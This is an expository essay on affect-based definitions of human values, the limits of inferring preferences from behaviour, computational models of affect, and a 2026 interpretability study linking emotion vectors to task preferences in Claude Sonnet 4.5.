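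Culture also shapes these intuitions, and Haidt suggests three ways it could do so. Children may be born able to develop many kinds of moral intuition and lose those their culture neglects, much as they lose the ability to hear differences between speech sounds that their language doesn't use. They may also absorb ideas from daily customs. Temples in Orissa, India, have zones of increasing purity. Foreigners and dogs may go near the entrance, worshippers who have bathed may enter the courtyard, and only the Brahmin priest may enter the inner sanctum. Someone who has followed such rules since childhood may later find the idea of sacredness self-evident. Finally, children learn from their peers, and they may permanently adopt the norms around them between the ages of about 9 and 15.

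Sotala particularly likes the temple example. A child who has to behave differently in each zone needs concepts that link places to the right behaviour, and these concepts make later ideas with the same structure easy to grasp. This explains how the concepts form, but the feelings attached to them would still have to come from something rewarding or unpleasant, such as approval or scolding.

### When less emotional people judge differently

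Sotala concedes that the affect-based definition would not have predicted one finding about moral judgment. In dual-process models of morality, which the psychologist Joshua Greene developed, quick emotional reactions compete with slower reasoning about consequences. A standard dilemma asks whether it is acceptable to push one person off a footbridge to stop a runaway tram from killing five others. The models correctly predicted that less emotional people would more often give the "utilitarian" answer of saving the greater number.

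Suppose that pushing the person feels like −10 and saving the five feels like +8. The total is −2, so the answer is no. If a less emotional person has the same feelings at half the strength, the total is −1 and the answer is still no. The answer changes only if the horror of pushing weakens more than the concern for the five, or if the concern for the five comes from something other than feeling.

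Greene applied the theory in 2007 to patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who also give more utilitarian answers. If all of a person's values depended on this valuation region, damage to it should weaken the case for saving five people as well as the case against pushing one.

Psychologists disagree about what such answers reveal. Someone may accept the death because they reason impartially about everyone's interests, or because hurting a person bothers them less than it bothers most people. People with psychopathic traits also tend to accept it, and few would say they care unusually about the greater good. If the answers reflect reduced horror, Sotala could account for them by allowing some feelings to weaken more than others. But if they reflect reasoning that doesn't rely on affect, the definition leaves out part of what people value.

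### Eight criteria

Sotala judged the definition against eight criteria, in a part of the paper added after a reviewer pointed out that it had no evaluation.

| Criterion | Sotala's assessment |
|---|---|
| Psychologically realistic | Partly: it omits dual-process models and most of neuroscience, including the possibility that the brain has several learning systems |
| Compatible with differences between people | Yes: people find different things rewarding |
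| Testable | No: it is too unspecific to make new predictions |
| Integrated with existing theories | Moderately: it doesn't yet draw on fields such as sociology |
| Able to cover every kind of value | Yes: any concept can be a value |
| Able to model inner conflict and higher-order desires | Partly: it can represent a wish to quit a drug, but doesn't fully explain why people act against such wishes |
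| Able to model changing values | Yes: the brain constantly updates its value function |
| Able to extend existing values to new situations | Yes, in outline: by simulating how rewarding a person would find them |

A definition that lets any concept be a value, with any feeling attached, covers every human value because it rules almost nothing out, and it makes no new predictions for the same reason.

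The partial failure to account for inner conflict is more awkward, because inner conflict was one of Sotala's main complaints about preferences. Sotala suggests adding mental modules, some pursuing short-term reward and others long-term reward. Addiction would then occur when the short-term modules overpower the rest.

Sotala also applied the criteria to the closest rival, a 2015 proposal by Eren Sezener. Sezener models a person as an agent that maximises total reward, and proposes using the person's behaviour to infer the program that generates those rewards. That program could in principle represent any value, including one that changes over time. But the proposal is no more testable than Sotala's, seems not to allow for inner conflict, and has no obvious way to extend values to new situations.

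### Wanting to smoke and disliking it

*[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* explains inner conflict without separate modules. Byrnes imagines a smoker who wants to quit. The idea of smoking right now sometimes has strongly positive valence, so the smoker has a cigarette. But the smoker notices that these urges get in the way of quitting and comes to dislike them, so the thought "smoking appeals to me" takes on negative valence.

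Psychologists call an urge like this ego-dystonic, meaning that it conflicts with how a person wants to be. An ego-syntonic tendency, such as being inclined to honesty, is one that the person is glad to have. In Byrnes's account, the same signal that evaluates a cigarette also evaluates the smoker's urge for one. (Valence in Byrnes's sense need not match how pleasant the urge feels.)

What the smoker does depends on which thoughts come up and what they emphasise. If the thought of smoking is mostly about the taste and the relief, its valence is positive and the smoker lights up, but if the smoker mostly pictures themselves from the outside, giving in again, the valence is negative and they don't. Both kinds of thought will probably occur at different times. This helps with the problem Sotala left open, since a person can act against a higher-order desire whenever it isn't prominent enough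 in their thoughts, but it doesn't explain why the craving draws attention so easily.

The claim that a smoker "wants to quit" is ambiguous. Steiner's *Meta-Preferences Are Weird* gives three possible meanings. The smoker might take a pill that would stop them smoking. They might have certain emotions about quitting and talk in certain ways. Or, if they were training a superhuman AI, they might change its code so that it didn't count smoking among their real preferences. Steiner thinks these actions form a pattern but have no shared essence. On Byrnes's account, each involves a different thought with its own valence, so a smoker could talk sincerely about quitting and still not take the pill.

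### Why people don't do what they say they value

Byrnes uses the same idea to explain why people's professed values differ from their conduct. Saying "I'm going to quit smoking" is an action, and the valence of the thought of *saying* it determines whether someone does. When people speak, they think about how the listener will react, so their self-image is prominent, while the cigarettes they will have to refuse are distant and vague.

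Suppose being a person who quits has a valence of +4 for the smoker, and going without a cigarette has a valence of −5. When the smoker promises to quit, 80% of the weight might be on the kind of person they want to be and 20% on going without, which gives 3.2 − 1 = +2.2. When it is time to refuse a cigarette, the weights might shift to 30% and 70%, which gives 1.2 − 3.5 = −2.3. The smoker therefore makes the promise sincerely and then breaks it, although neither valence has changed.

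Byrnes therefore likes a simple definition, in which a person's values are whatever they say they are when asked, unless they are deliberately joking or provoking. These will mostly be things that sound good and that other people approve of, and they may have little influence on behaviour. Someone who values being a good friend can be a bad one, but the value should still have some effect. They may feel guilty, deny that they are a bad friend, make excuses, or avoid thinking about it. If they do none of these, Byrnes would say that they were lying or confused about having the value.

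Under Sotala's definition, smoking is one of the smoker's values, along with health and family, if the smoker feels good about cigarettes. Byrnes would include it only if the smoker said it was one of their values. He regards this mostly as a disagreement about words. Neither list is quite the same as a person's considered values. Sotala's includes attractions the person might reject on reflection, and a quick answer to a question about one's values may depend more on how it will sound than on reflection. Asking in private might not fully solve that problem, since Byrnes thinks that people's self-image also affects what they tell themselves.

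### Reflection without a fixed end point

Even the values people reach by thinking for a long time may depend on affect. Haidt describes what happens when intuitions conflict. Abortion may feel wrong to someone who is thinking about the fetus and right when they think about the woman. They build a case for each judgment in turn and stop when one side feels right.

In Byrnes's account, a person trying to work out what is right may picture a child suffering, consider whether to trust their gut or think more slowly, and wonder what their friends would say if they could read these thoughts. Each thought has a valence, and the brain keeps learning throughout. Byrnes sees no reason why this process should lead to only one possible conclusion. The axioms of mathematics fix what anyone can prove from them, but a person who reflects can change the rules along the way. For instance, if they come to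 like the idea of trusting their gut, arguments will count for less from then on.

The order in which people consider questions may also matter. Sotala suggests that when one side of a dilemma wins, the intuitions on the losing side might weaken. Suppose a person's intuitions about honesty, loyalty and mercy have strengths of 6, 5 and 4, and an intuition's strength drops by 2 whenever it loses. The person must decide whether to report a friend's fraud, which sets loyalty against honesty, and whether to forgive someone who betrayed another friend, which sets loyalty against mercy.

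If they start with the fraud, honesty outweighs loyalty, and loyalty drops to 3. Mercy then outweighs loyalty, so they forgive the betrayal. If they start with the betrayal, loyalty outweighs mercy, and mercy drops to 2. They then report the fraud, which lowers loyalty to 3, but loyalty still outweighs mercy, so they won't forgive the betrayal even if they reconsider it. The same person with the same intuitions ends up forgiving or unforgiving depending on which problem came first.

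However, they report the fraud either way. The path a person's reflection takes can affect their conclusions on some questions but not others, and Byrnes's argument doesn't show how many questions are of each kind.

Steiner compares following one's preferences about one's own preferences to water flowing downhill. The water might settle in a nearby lake, which stands for a recognisable version of the same person with somewhat more consistent values. Or it might run into a river and out to sea. The sea stands for a dull state in which many different people would end up the same, with little left of who they had been. Steiner doubts that real changes are this smooth, since people sometimes change their preferences in sudden jumps.

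Byrnes also expects different people to reach different conclusions, even if each person's reflection settles. Almost everyone has the same kinds of innate drive, but the relative strengths of those drives seem to vary between people. One person might feel compassion acutely while another mainly wants admiration, and moral questions often require a trade-off between such motives. Byrnes worries that changes in values from one generation to the next may be closer to a random walk than to progress, and look like progress only because each generation judges the past by its own values. This is a guess about history, and Byrnes describes these broader conclusions as tentative.

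### Worley's proposal and the case of heroin

Gordon Worley, who writes about AI alignment, made the more radical proposal in *Values, Valence, and Alignment* (2019) that values are nothing more than the experience of the brain adding up its valence signals. Worley uses "valence" to mean a feedback signal that indicates whether one of the brain's many control systems is moving towards its setpoint. Worley agrees with Carruthers that valence and value are closely connected. But Carruthers treats valence as a representation of value, and Worley thinks this is backwards because it explains something simple in terms of something more complicated.

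Worley gives the idea a mathematical form. In slightly simplified notation:

P(x) = A(v₁(x), v₂(x), …, vₙ(x))

Here x is a possible state of the world as the person perceives it. Each v is the valence that one control system produces in that state, and A combines them into a single number, P(x). The person prefers x to y if P(x) is greater than P(y). If A adds the valences, a walk home in the dark might score +3 for the dinner waiting there and −5 for the danger, a total of −2. Staying put might score −1 for hunger and 0 for danger, a total of −1, so the person stays.

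Defining values by valence is attractive because valence is, in principle, observable. To infer values from behaviour, a researcher has to assume something about how people's choices relate to what they want, and people's mistakes are evidence against any simple assumption. Worley hopes to replace much of this philosophical problem with a neuroscientific one. The proposal depends on future neuroscience confirming the link between values and valence. Worley also admits that the formula ranks every possible state of the world, which no finite brain could do, and that it describes a person at one instant without identifying their lasting or ideal values.

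A commenter objected that people are the result of a brain learning from valence, not maximisers of valence. Most people don't want to take heroin, even though it would produce an enormously positive signal. If they had grown up on some super-heroin, they would probably want nothing else. But they didn't, and their refusal is a real preference even though it doesn't maximise the signal that shaped it. The commenter argued that researchers would have to study behaviour after all to discover such preferences, and would face much the same philosophical problems as before.

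The objection depends on the difference between reward and learned value. Suppose someone who has never taken heroin values taking it at −8, based on what they have heard about addiction, and a dose would produce a reward of 50. They choose by the learned value, so they refuse. If someone forced them to take it, with a learning rate of 0.1, the value would rise from −8 to −2.2 after one dose and to about +3 after two.

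Worley's formula uses the valence a person would have *in* each state, so it seems to rank being on heroin very highly. Sotala's definition does better for someone who finds the concept of heroin repellent, because it uses the feelings they attach to concepts now. But after two doses those feelings would change, and the definition would count heroin as something they value. It gives no reason to prefer the earlier result.

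Worley replied that brain scans would still help. Observing neurons is a far more detailed way of observing behaviour, so researchers would need weaker assumptions to infer what someone values. That is a good reason to study the brain, but it doesn't fix how the definition ranks heroin.

The same objection came up in a discussion of *Human preferences as RL critic values*, which proposes that human preferences are largely the output of a critic, the part of a learning system that estimates future reward. On this view, the idea of freedom appeals to people because their critic has learned to predict high reward from it. A commenter replied that the critic would rate heroin very highly, so people's refusal to take it must be stored in the actor, the part that chooses what to do. The post's author answered that people refuse because they imagine stealing and scrounging for the next dose, and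 the critic rates that future as terrible.

Both are partly right. A critic that has learned about addiction can produce the refusal of heroin, so the refusal is compatible with choosing by learned value. But the commenter is right on the main point, that a researcher who had only a person's reward circuits, without the history that trained the rest of the brain, could not work out that the person doesn't want heroin.

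Worley returned to the idea the following year in *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020). Steiner commented on the post that the brain plausibly computes a single currency for rating most decisions, but that this doesn't make the currency human values. When people talk about values, they mean patterns in what someone prefers, intends and finds beautiful, which exist at a higher level of description than the currency. A complete account of the currency could help explain those patterns, as an account of ink helps explain how a letter came to be on the page, but it would not be enough to identify them.

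### Where values come from and which ones count

Worley, Sotala and Byrnes all make the causal claim that people acquire their values through valence. A separate, normative claim is that valence determines which of those values should count, for example when they conflict or when someone is deciding on another person's behalf. The causal claim could be true even if the normative one is false.

How a person came to value something doesn't settle what they value now, though the two are easy to confuse. *Contra hard moral anti-realism*, a blog post, says that values originate as rules of thumb that reliably increase long-term valence, and "thus are" such rules. When readers find that they value something other than experience for its own sake, the post offers as one explanation that the thing is a means to improving somebody's experience. But if a woman cares about honesty because her parents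 praised her as a child for telling the truth, it doesn't follow that praise is what she cares about now, or that she should lie when nobody would find out.

A value's origin can also seem to count against it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine challenges based on the evolutionary origins of values. Anyone who appeals to a value's origin to defend or undermine it needs a further premise about why the origin matters.

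The smoker's craving and dislike of the craving both come from valence, so the causal claim doesn't settle which one reflects what the smoker values. If the stronger feeling counts, the answer may change several times a day. Sotala's preference for liking over wanting would discount a craving for something that brings no pleasure, but many smokers enjoy their cigarettes.

Giving priority to a person's feelings about their own desires would favour quitting, which seems right here. But it would also give priority to the shame that a girl from a strict religious family feels about loving dancing. She may have learned that shame entirely from other people's disapproval, and few people would say that it automatically reveals her true values. She might reject it after long reflection, but if the outcome of reflection depends on the path it takes, somebody still has to say which kind of reflection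 has authority.

One reply is that people can judge only by valence. Byrnes imagines telling someone that it is important to wear trousers with an even number of belt loops. The listener isn't persuaded, because they don't care about belt loops. Telling them that a principle would bring justice to the oppressed works only if justice already appeals to them. If this is right, a moral argument can move someone only by drawing on valence at some point, but it doesn't follow that the most moving argument is the best one.

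If there is a moral truth independent of human drives, Byrnes sees no particular reason why reflection would find it. If there isn't, its absence is no reason to rest instead of seeking justice, because the wish to rest also comes from valence and has no better foundation. People still have to make decisions using whatever motives they have. That may be enough for a smoker deciding whether to light a cigarette, but someone who wants to act on the smoker's behalf still needs a rule for choosing between the craving and the wish to be rid of it.

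## What a working model would have to specify

To act on a smoker's behalf, an AI system would need a procedure for turning the smoker's feelings into decisions. Sotala outlined one, though none of its steps has an algorithm yet. The system would find out what a person finds rewarding, map their concepts to feelings, rank outcomes, simulate the person in situations the map doesn't cover, and check its own plans against the person's values.

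### Sotala's procedure, step by step

Sotala's examples of sources of reward are physical events such as food and pain, the good or bad side of emotions, moral intuitions, and perhaps the needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (closeness to other people), which self-determination theory treats as universal. Researchers wouldn't have to complete this list if the system had a suitable definition of a source of reward, because it could then look for each person's sources itself. Sotala doesn't supply that definition, and it would be hard to write. The list includes moral intuitions as sources of reward, but on Sotala's account an intuition such as disgust at incest comes from a feeling attached to a concept, which makes it a product of earlier rewards. The system would therefore need a way to tell which feelings train the others.

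To build the map, the system needs an inventory of the person's concepts and a way to measure the feeling attached to each. Researchers could do something like this for DeepMind's game-playing program because it computes values as explicit numbers that they can read, but a brain has no such labelled output. Each entry in the map also has to be a formula rather than a fixed number, because the feeling attached to "salty soup" changes with the body's sodium level, the other dishes on offer, and what the person believes is in the bowl. There is no algorithm for finding these formulas.

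The system would then rank outcomes using mechanisms similar to the brain's. That requires knowing those mechanisms, but theorists disagree about whether the brain adds feelings up, follows them in parallel, or compares options one feature at a time. Sotala suggests that when a person's values conflict, the system could predict which side would feel right to the person after they had considered each one, as Haidt describes. The order of the questions can change the answer, so the system would also need a rule for choosing the order.

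Sotala suggests that if a person could end up with any of several sets of values, the system might nudge them towards the set that is easiest to satisfy, provided their present values allow it. Many such systems could steer whole populations towards values that most people could share. But ease is a questionable criterion. If a teenager might come to care about either ending malaria or keeping a tidy garden, the system would steer them towards the garden because that is easier to achieve.

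When the map gives no clear answer, the system would estimate how much reward the person would get from living in the new circumstances, and so how much they would come to value them. If someone is offered a job in a country they have never visited, a good prediction of how they would feel after a year there is more useful than how they feel about the country now. But the same method would also rate heroin highly, because a simulated addict would value it. The simulation needs a rule that distinguishes learning what something is like from becoming a different person, and Sotala doesn't give one.

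The last step could catch such cases. It draws on Paul Christiano's idea of an approval-directed agent, a system that does what a person would approve of. Before acting, the value learner works out whether the person would endorse the action, given their values. If the person would object to having their brain rewritten to produce more reward, the value learner must not do it.

This check relies on the same map as the other steps, so a mistake in the map could make a bad plan look acceptable. The check must also specify which version of a person's values to use. Suppose a person accepts any change that moves one of their values by 1 point or less. If the system uses the values as they stand after each change, ten 1-point changes would all pass, although the person would have refused a single change of 10. Using the original values every time would prevent this, but it would also hold people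 to values they have since outgrown. Sotala calls that "value lock-in" and wants to avoid it.

### The choices in a full specification

A complete model would have to settle at least six things:

- The innate rewards. The model needs a list of events that are good or bad without learning, with the strength of each and the conditions that switch it on. Pain and hunger are the easy entries. Byrnes's account also relies on social drives, and how those work is still an open question.
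- The concepts. Valence might attach to a single food, to a whole category, or to a combination such as "rival loses". Without the combinations, a plain sum can't reproduce a football fan's feelings.
- The context variables. Candidates include bodily need, the alternatives, mood, beliefs and the current goal. If alternatives matter, the model must also say how widely to draw the setting.
- The combining rule. A plain sum and a sum weighted by attention can lead to opposite decisions from the same feelings.
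- The update rule. This determines how far a valence moves after each experience, whether thought alone can move it, and whether enough safe walks erase a fear or only quieten it.
- The signal that counts. Wanting, liking, expected feeling and approval on reflection can all disagree, and the model has to say which of them it reports as the person's values.

Some of the same choices arise in more formal models of values. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) leaves affect out and represents each value as a branching diagram, with a general concept such as fairness at the top, more specific versions of it below, and properties that a computer can check at the bottom. Osman and d'Inverno developed the fairness example with users of uHelp, an app through which people ask their social network for everyday help. A group of single mothers took fairness to mean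 that nobody should ask for much more help than they offer. That made no sense for a group of volunteers supporting older people, because the older people mostly ask for help without offering any. For this group, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

Every concept in the diagram can have a level of importance, for example from −1 (strongly opposed) to 1 (strongly supported). The importance of a general concept must be some kind of average of the importance of the concepts directly below it, but Osman and d'Inverno leave the kind of average to whoever builds the system. If three versions of fairness have an importance of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.8, their mean is 0.3 and their median is 0.8. A system that weighs fairness against privacy, with an importance of 0.5, would put privacy first if it used the mean and fairness first if it used the median. The starting numbers must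 also come from people or a separate learning process, so the framework begins roughly where Sotala's procedure would end.

### A toy agent with three rankings

A toy agent with invented numbers shows how the choices interact. It can have salty broth, a sweet cake or an apple. On an ordinary day, each unit of sugar is worth 2 to it and each unit of salt −1, and it has stored the resulting values. Today it has been sweating for hours and is short of salt, so each unit of salt is worth 3. It has also resolved to eat less cake. The last column shows how it feels, on reflection, about being someone who chooses each food.

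| Food | Salt | Sugar | Stored value | Value for present need | Approval on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broth | 3 | 0 | −3 | 9 | 1 |
| Cake | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | −5 |
| Apple | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The foods rank cake, apple, broth by stored value; broth, cake, apple by present need; and apple, broth, cake by approval. All three rankings could accurately record how the agent feels about something.

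The designer could combine present need and approval in a weighted average. With 20% of the weight on need, the apple scores 3.6 and the broth 2.6, so the agent should have the apple. With 40% on need, the broth wins by 4.2 to 3.2. The scores are equal at 30%. Neither the table nor more accurate measurements of the agent's feelings would determine the weight.

The update rule also causes a problem once the agent drinks the broth. With a learning rate of 0.1, the stored value rises from −3 to −1.8, because the broth was worth 9 at the time. When the agent has recovered, the broth is worth −3 again, so the stored value is too high. Storing a separate value for each bodily state would avoid this, but the agent would have to start learning afresh in every new state. The cake's value of 6 might also depend on which other foods the agent usually sees beside it, as experiments on relative coding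 suggest.

### Why behaviour can't settle the model

An observer cannot infer what the agent values from its choice of broth without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is true even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.

They split an agent into a reward function, R, which says how good each outcome is, and a planner, p, which turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and all its biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, which they write as p(R). Many different pairs produce the same behaviour:

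| Rewards for broth, cake and apple | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 6, 2 | Takes the highest reward | Broth |
| −9, −6, −2 | Takes the lowest reward | Broth |
| 0, 0, 0 | Takes broth whatever the rewards are | Broth |

The second row works for any agent. For every planner p there is an opposite planner, −p, that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Giving the opposite planner the opposite rewards therefore cancels out:

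(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A person who competently pursues what they love behaves exactly like a person who hates the same things but pursues them with perfect consistency. Watching them for longer doesn't reveal which is which, because they behave the same way in every situation.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. The reversed pair needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. The pair in the third row is simpler than both, since it describes only the behaviour. A pair in which the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do, and is therefore perfectly rational, is also simpler than both.

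A realistic description of a person would probably be longer than either of these, because it has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A faithful planner has to reproduce such details. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture, but the result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on it.

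An AI system that guesses the wrong rewards could do serious harm. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which the system's regret is at least half the worst possible, where regret is the shortfall from the best it could have achieved.

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is consistent with the proof because people share normative assumptions, which don't come from observation alone, such as what counts as a sensible choice. The assumption that people usually try to get what they consider good is enough to rule out the reversed pair, and few people would object to an AI system that made it. But it doesn't help with the smoker, because people who share it can still disagree about whether the mistake is lighting the cigarette or resenting the urge.

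*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) builds on this result and proposes that an observer who knew both a person's behaviour and their irrationalities could deduce their preferences. This would often work, but it fails when behaviour doesn't depend on rewards. If an agent takes broth whatever its rewards are, an observer can understand its planner completely and still learn nothing about its rewards. Strong habits in people come close to this.

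### What measurements of affect could add

Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker as an example of better evidence. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is betting so confidently that he may have a stronger one. She calls. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and judge from his manner that he will. She takes the same action in both cases, but her rewards are opposite. We could tell the two cases apart if we could read the procedure in her head. In the first, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while in the second she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

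This only works if we know that a certain quantity in her head stands for her chance of winning. Neural activity has no labels, unlike variables in a computer program, whose names can still mislead. Researchers have to work out what the activity stands for from its causes and effects.

Affect is a promising source of evidence about what an agent values. If the toy agent licks its lips at the broth, rates it as pleasant, and shows activity in brain regions that respond to other good things, it is very implausible that it loathes broth and seeks out what it loathes. Measuring these responses before and after the agent loses salt would separate the broth's stored value from its value for the agent's present need. Measuring the agent's response to the thought of being a cake-eater would give some evidence about the third column.

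Each measurement depends on its own assumption, such as that lip-licking means pleasure. Researchers usually justify these assumptions by comparing the measure with people's reports or choices, which brings back some of the original uncertainty. The evidence still has value, because a reversed explanation has to reverse every measure at once. But even perfect measurements would only fill in the table, not determine which column to act on.

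Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, also argue that affect could provide information about people's values that behaviour leaves out. Behaviour depends on both what people value and what they believe. A racing heart, for example, can feel like attraction or like the effect of exercise, depending on what the person thinks caused it. Asking people what they want doesn't solve this, because self-report is a poor measure of preference. They propose that AI systems should model how people's feelings form, along with the bodily signals behind them, which would narrow down the possible explanations for people's behaviour.

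Sennesh and Ramstead have so far outlined such a model only for *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that moves towards some chemicals and away from others. Its sensory neurons signal relative change, so a rise in concentration from 10 to 20 produces the same signal as a rise from 100 to 200. Other neurons track the state of its body and seem to set how much each chemical matters. Sennesh and Ramstead chose the worm because it doesn't learn to associate events across time. Its movements reflect what it senses now, so researchers don't have to guess what it expects. The worm is a sensible place to start, but it lacks the learned value function that Sotala identifies with human values, and modelling that function is the hardest part.

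### Programs that implement part of the theory

Researchers have built programs that implement some of these choices. In 2008, Robert Marinier and John Laird gave a learning agent simple appraisals of its own progress. According to Sotala, this agent learned a task in a toy environment faster than a standard agent because its appraisals gave it frequent feedback, while the standard agent received none until it reached the goal.

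Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2009), in *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion*, explain where such appraisals could come from. Using Soar, a general program for modelling thought, they argue that an agent already computes most of what an appraisal needs when it decides what to attend to and what to do. In their example, a person presses a button to turn off a light, but the experimenter has secretly disabled the button. The person predicted with high confidence that the light would go off, so they are surprised when it stays on. They may feel shame if they think they broke the button, or anger if they blame the experimenter.

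In *Learning by Appraising*, Sequeira, Melo and Paiva similarly used four dimensions from appraisal theories to build rewards for an agent that could perceive only part of its surroundings. Appraisals in this line of work help an agent learn how to behave, but we learn much less from them about how a person comes to have the goals they have.

A more recent program makes the calculation of affect itself explicit. Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect*, implemented a theory by the psychologist Agnes Moors, one of the co-authors. In this theory, affect has two parts. One depends on how far the agent is from its goal, and the other on how likely its best available action is to get it there:

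- Affect from distance = −v × D if the agent is short of its goal, or v if it has reached it
- Affect from prospects = v × p
- Total affect = the sum of the two

Here v is the importance of the goal, D is the distance from it, and p is the chance of reaching it by the best action.

In one simulation, an agent walks along a corridor towards a goal five steps away. Each step has a 10% chance of dropping it into a trap, which counts as eight steps from the goal. The fourth column shows the totals the equations give with v set to 1. The last column shows the results when we measure the same distances in units five times as large.

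| Position | From distance | From prospects | Total | Total in larger units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps away | −5 | 0.59 | −4.41 | −0.41 |
| 3 steps away | −3 | 0.73 | −2.27 | 0.13 |
| 1 step away | −1 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| In the trap | −8 | 0 | −8 | −1.6 |

The agent's affect improves as it approaches the goal and drops sharply if it falls into the trap, as one would expect of a person. The rising chance of success produces anticipation, so Hilpert and colleagues didn't need a separate mechanism for it. They can also distinguish bad feelings caused by losing progress toward the goal from those caused by success becoming less likely.

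But whether the agent feels good or bad on the way depends on the units. In the original units, its affect stays negative until it arrives, and in the larger units it is positive from three steps away. The theory doesn't specify the form of these functions, so Hilpert and colleagues chose simple ones as a starting point and plan to test alternatives against data from people. Their agent also has only one goal, learns nothing, and carries no feeling over from one moment to the next. Above all, the programmer sets the goal and its importance. The program calculates how an agent would feel given what it values, whereas a value learner has to infer what an agent values from how it feels.

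### Valence and task preference in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In a language model, researchers can find an internal pattern linked to an emotion, change it, and see whether preferences change too, which is very hard to do in people. In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*).

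The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, such as "blissful", "calm" and "hostile". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, without using the word. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. This gave each emotion a vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that represents the concept.

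These vectors differed from one another mainly along a dimension close to valence. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions on this dimension correlated at 0.81 with the ratings of pleasantness. As Sofroniew and colleagues say, this isn't very surprising, because the model learned from text in which people describe emotions.

To measure preferences, they wrote a list of 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every pair, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They converted the answers into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players by their results against each other. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

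They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how active each emotion vector was as the model read the description. Activities tended to score higher the more they activated the "blissful" vector (r = 0.71) and lower the more they activated the "hostile" vector (r = −0.74). Each of these two vectors could therefore account for about half of the variation in preference.

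A correlation might arise only because pleasant activities have pleasant descriptions. So the researchers added emotion vectors to the model's internal activity while it read half of the activities, left the other half alone, and repeated the choices. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the altered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model would have chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, those that had correlated most strongly with preference also changed it most (r = 0.85).

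This is good evidence that the vectors influence the model's stated preferences. It goes further than the study of happiness ratings in OpenAI's models, which looked only at what the models wrote. It also helps with the problem of unlabelled signals, because the researchers identified the vectors from stories about emotions and then found, in a separate test, that the pleasant ones make the model more likely to choose an option.

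Finding emotion vectors in a language model doesn't show that the model feels anything. The vectors represent concepts of emotions, and a system can represent an emotion without feeling it, as a reader can understand a character's grief without grieving. The same vectors respond to the emotions of the user, a fictional character, and the assistant that the model plays, and they track whichever emotion is relevant to the next stretch of text. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that when Claude writes a story, the vectors temporarily track the character's emotions.

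Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a lasting emotional state that a speaker might have without expressing it. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters showed, hid or didn't mention an emotion. It identified the emotion in 39% to 83% of new examples, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The language model might still store such a state in a form that this method misses. The study doesn't settle whether language models can have experiences.

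The results also don't settle what the model values. The questions were hypothetical, and the researchers determined the model's choices by comparing how strongly it favored "A" and "B" as its next word. The model didn't have to do the activity it chose or give up the other one. People's stated values often differ from their conduct, and a language model's could too.

The steering results also have two possible explanations. Adding the "blissful" vector might affect how the model evaluates an activity, making the model favour it as anticipated pleasure might make a person favour it. Or the vector might affect what the model is evaluating, by changing what the description seems to mean. Formatting tables would then read like a blissful way to spend an afternoon, and the model would pick it because a typical character would.

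The model's preferences were very similar before and after its training as an assistant, except that it liked harmful and unsafe activities less afterward. The earlier version had already learned to predict text, so much of the ranking seems to come from human writing about what people, or helpful characters, like to do. This makes it harder to say whose values the preferences are.

Finally, the experiment measured one kind of preference in one kind of setting. The toy agent's three columns would each need a different test. Researchers could check whether the model's ranking changes with its circumstances, whether the model would endorse the ranking after considering arguments against it, and whether steering also changes which tasks the model keeps working on when it is free to stop.
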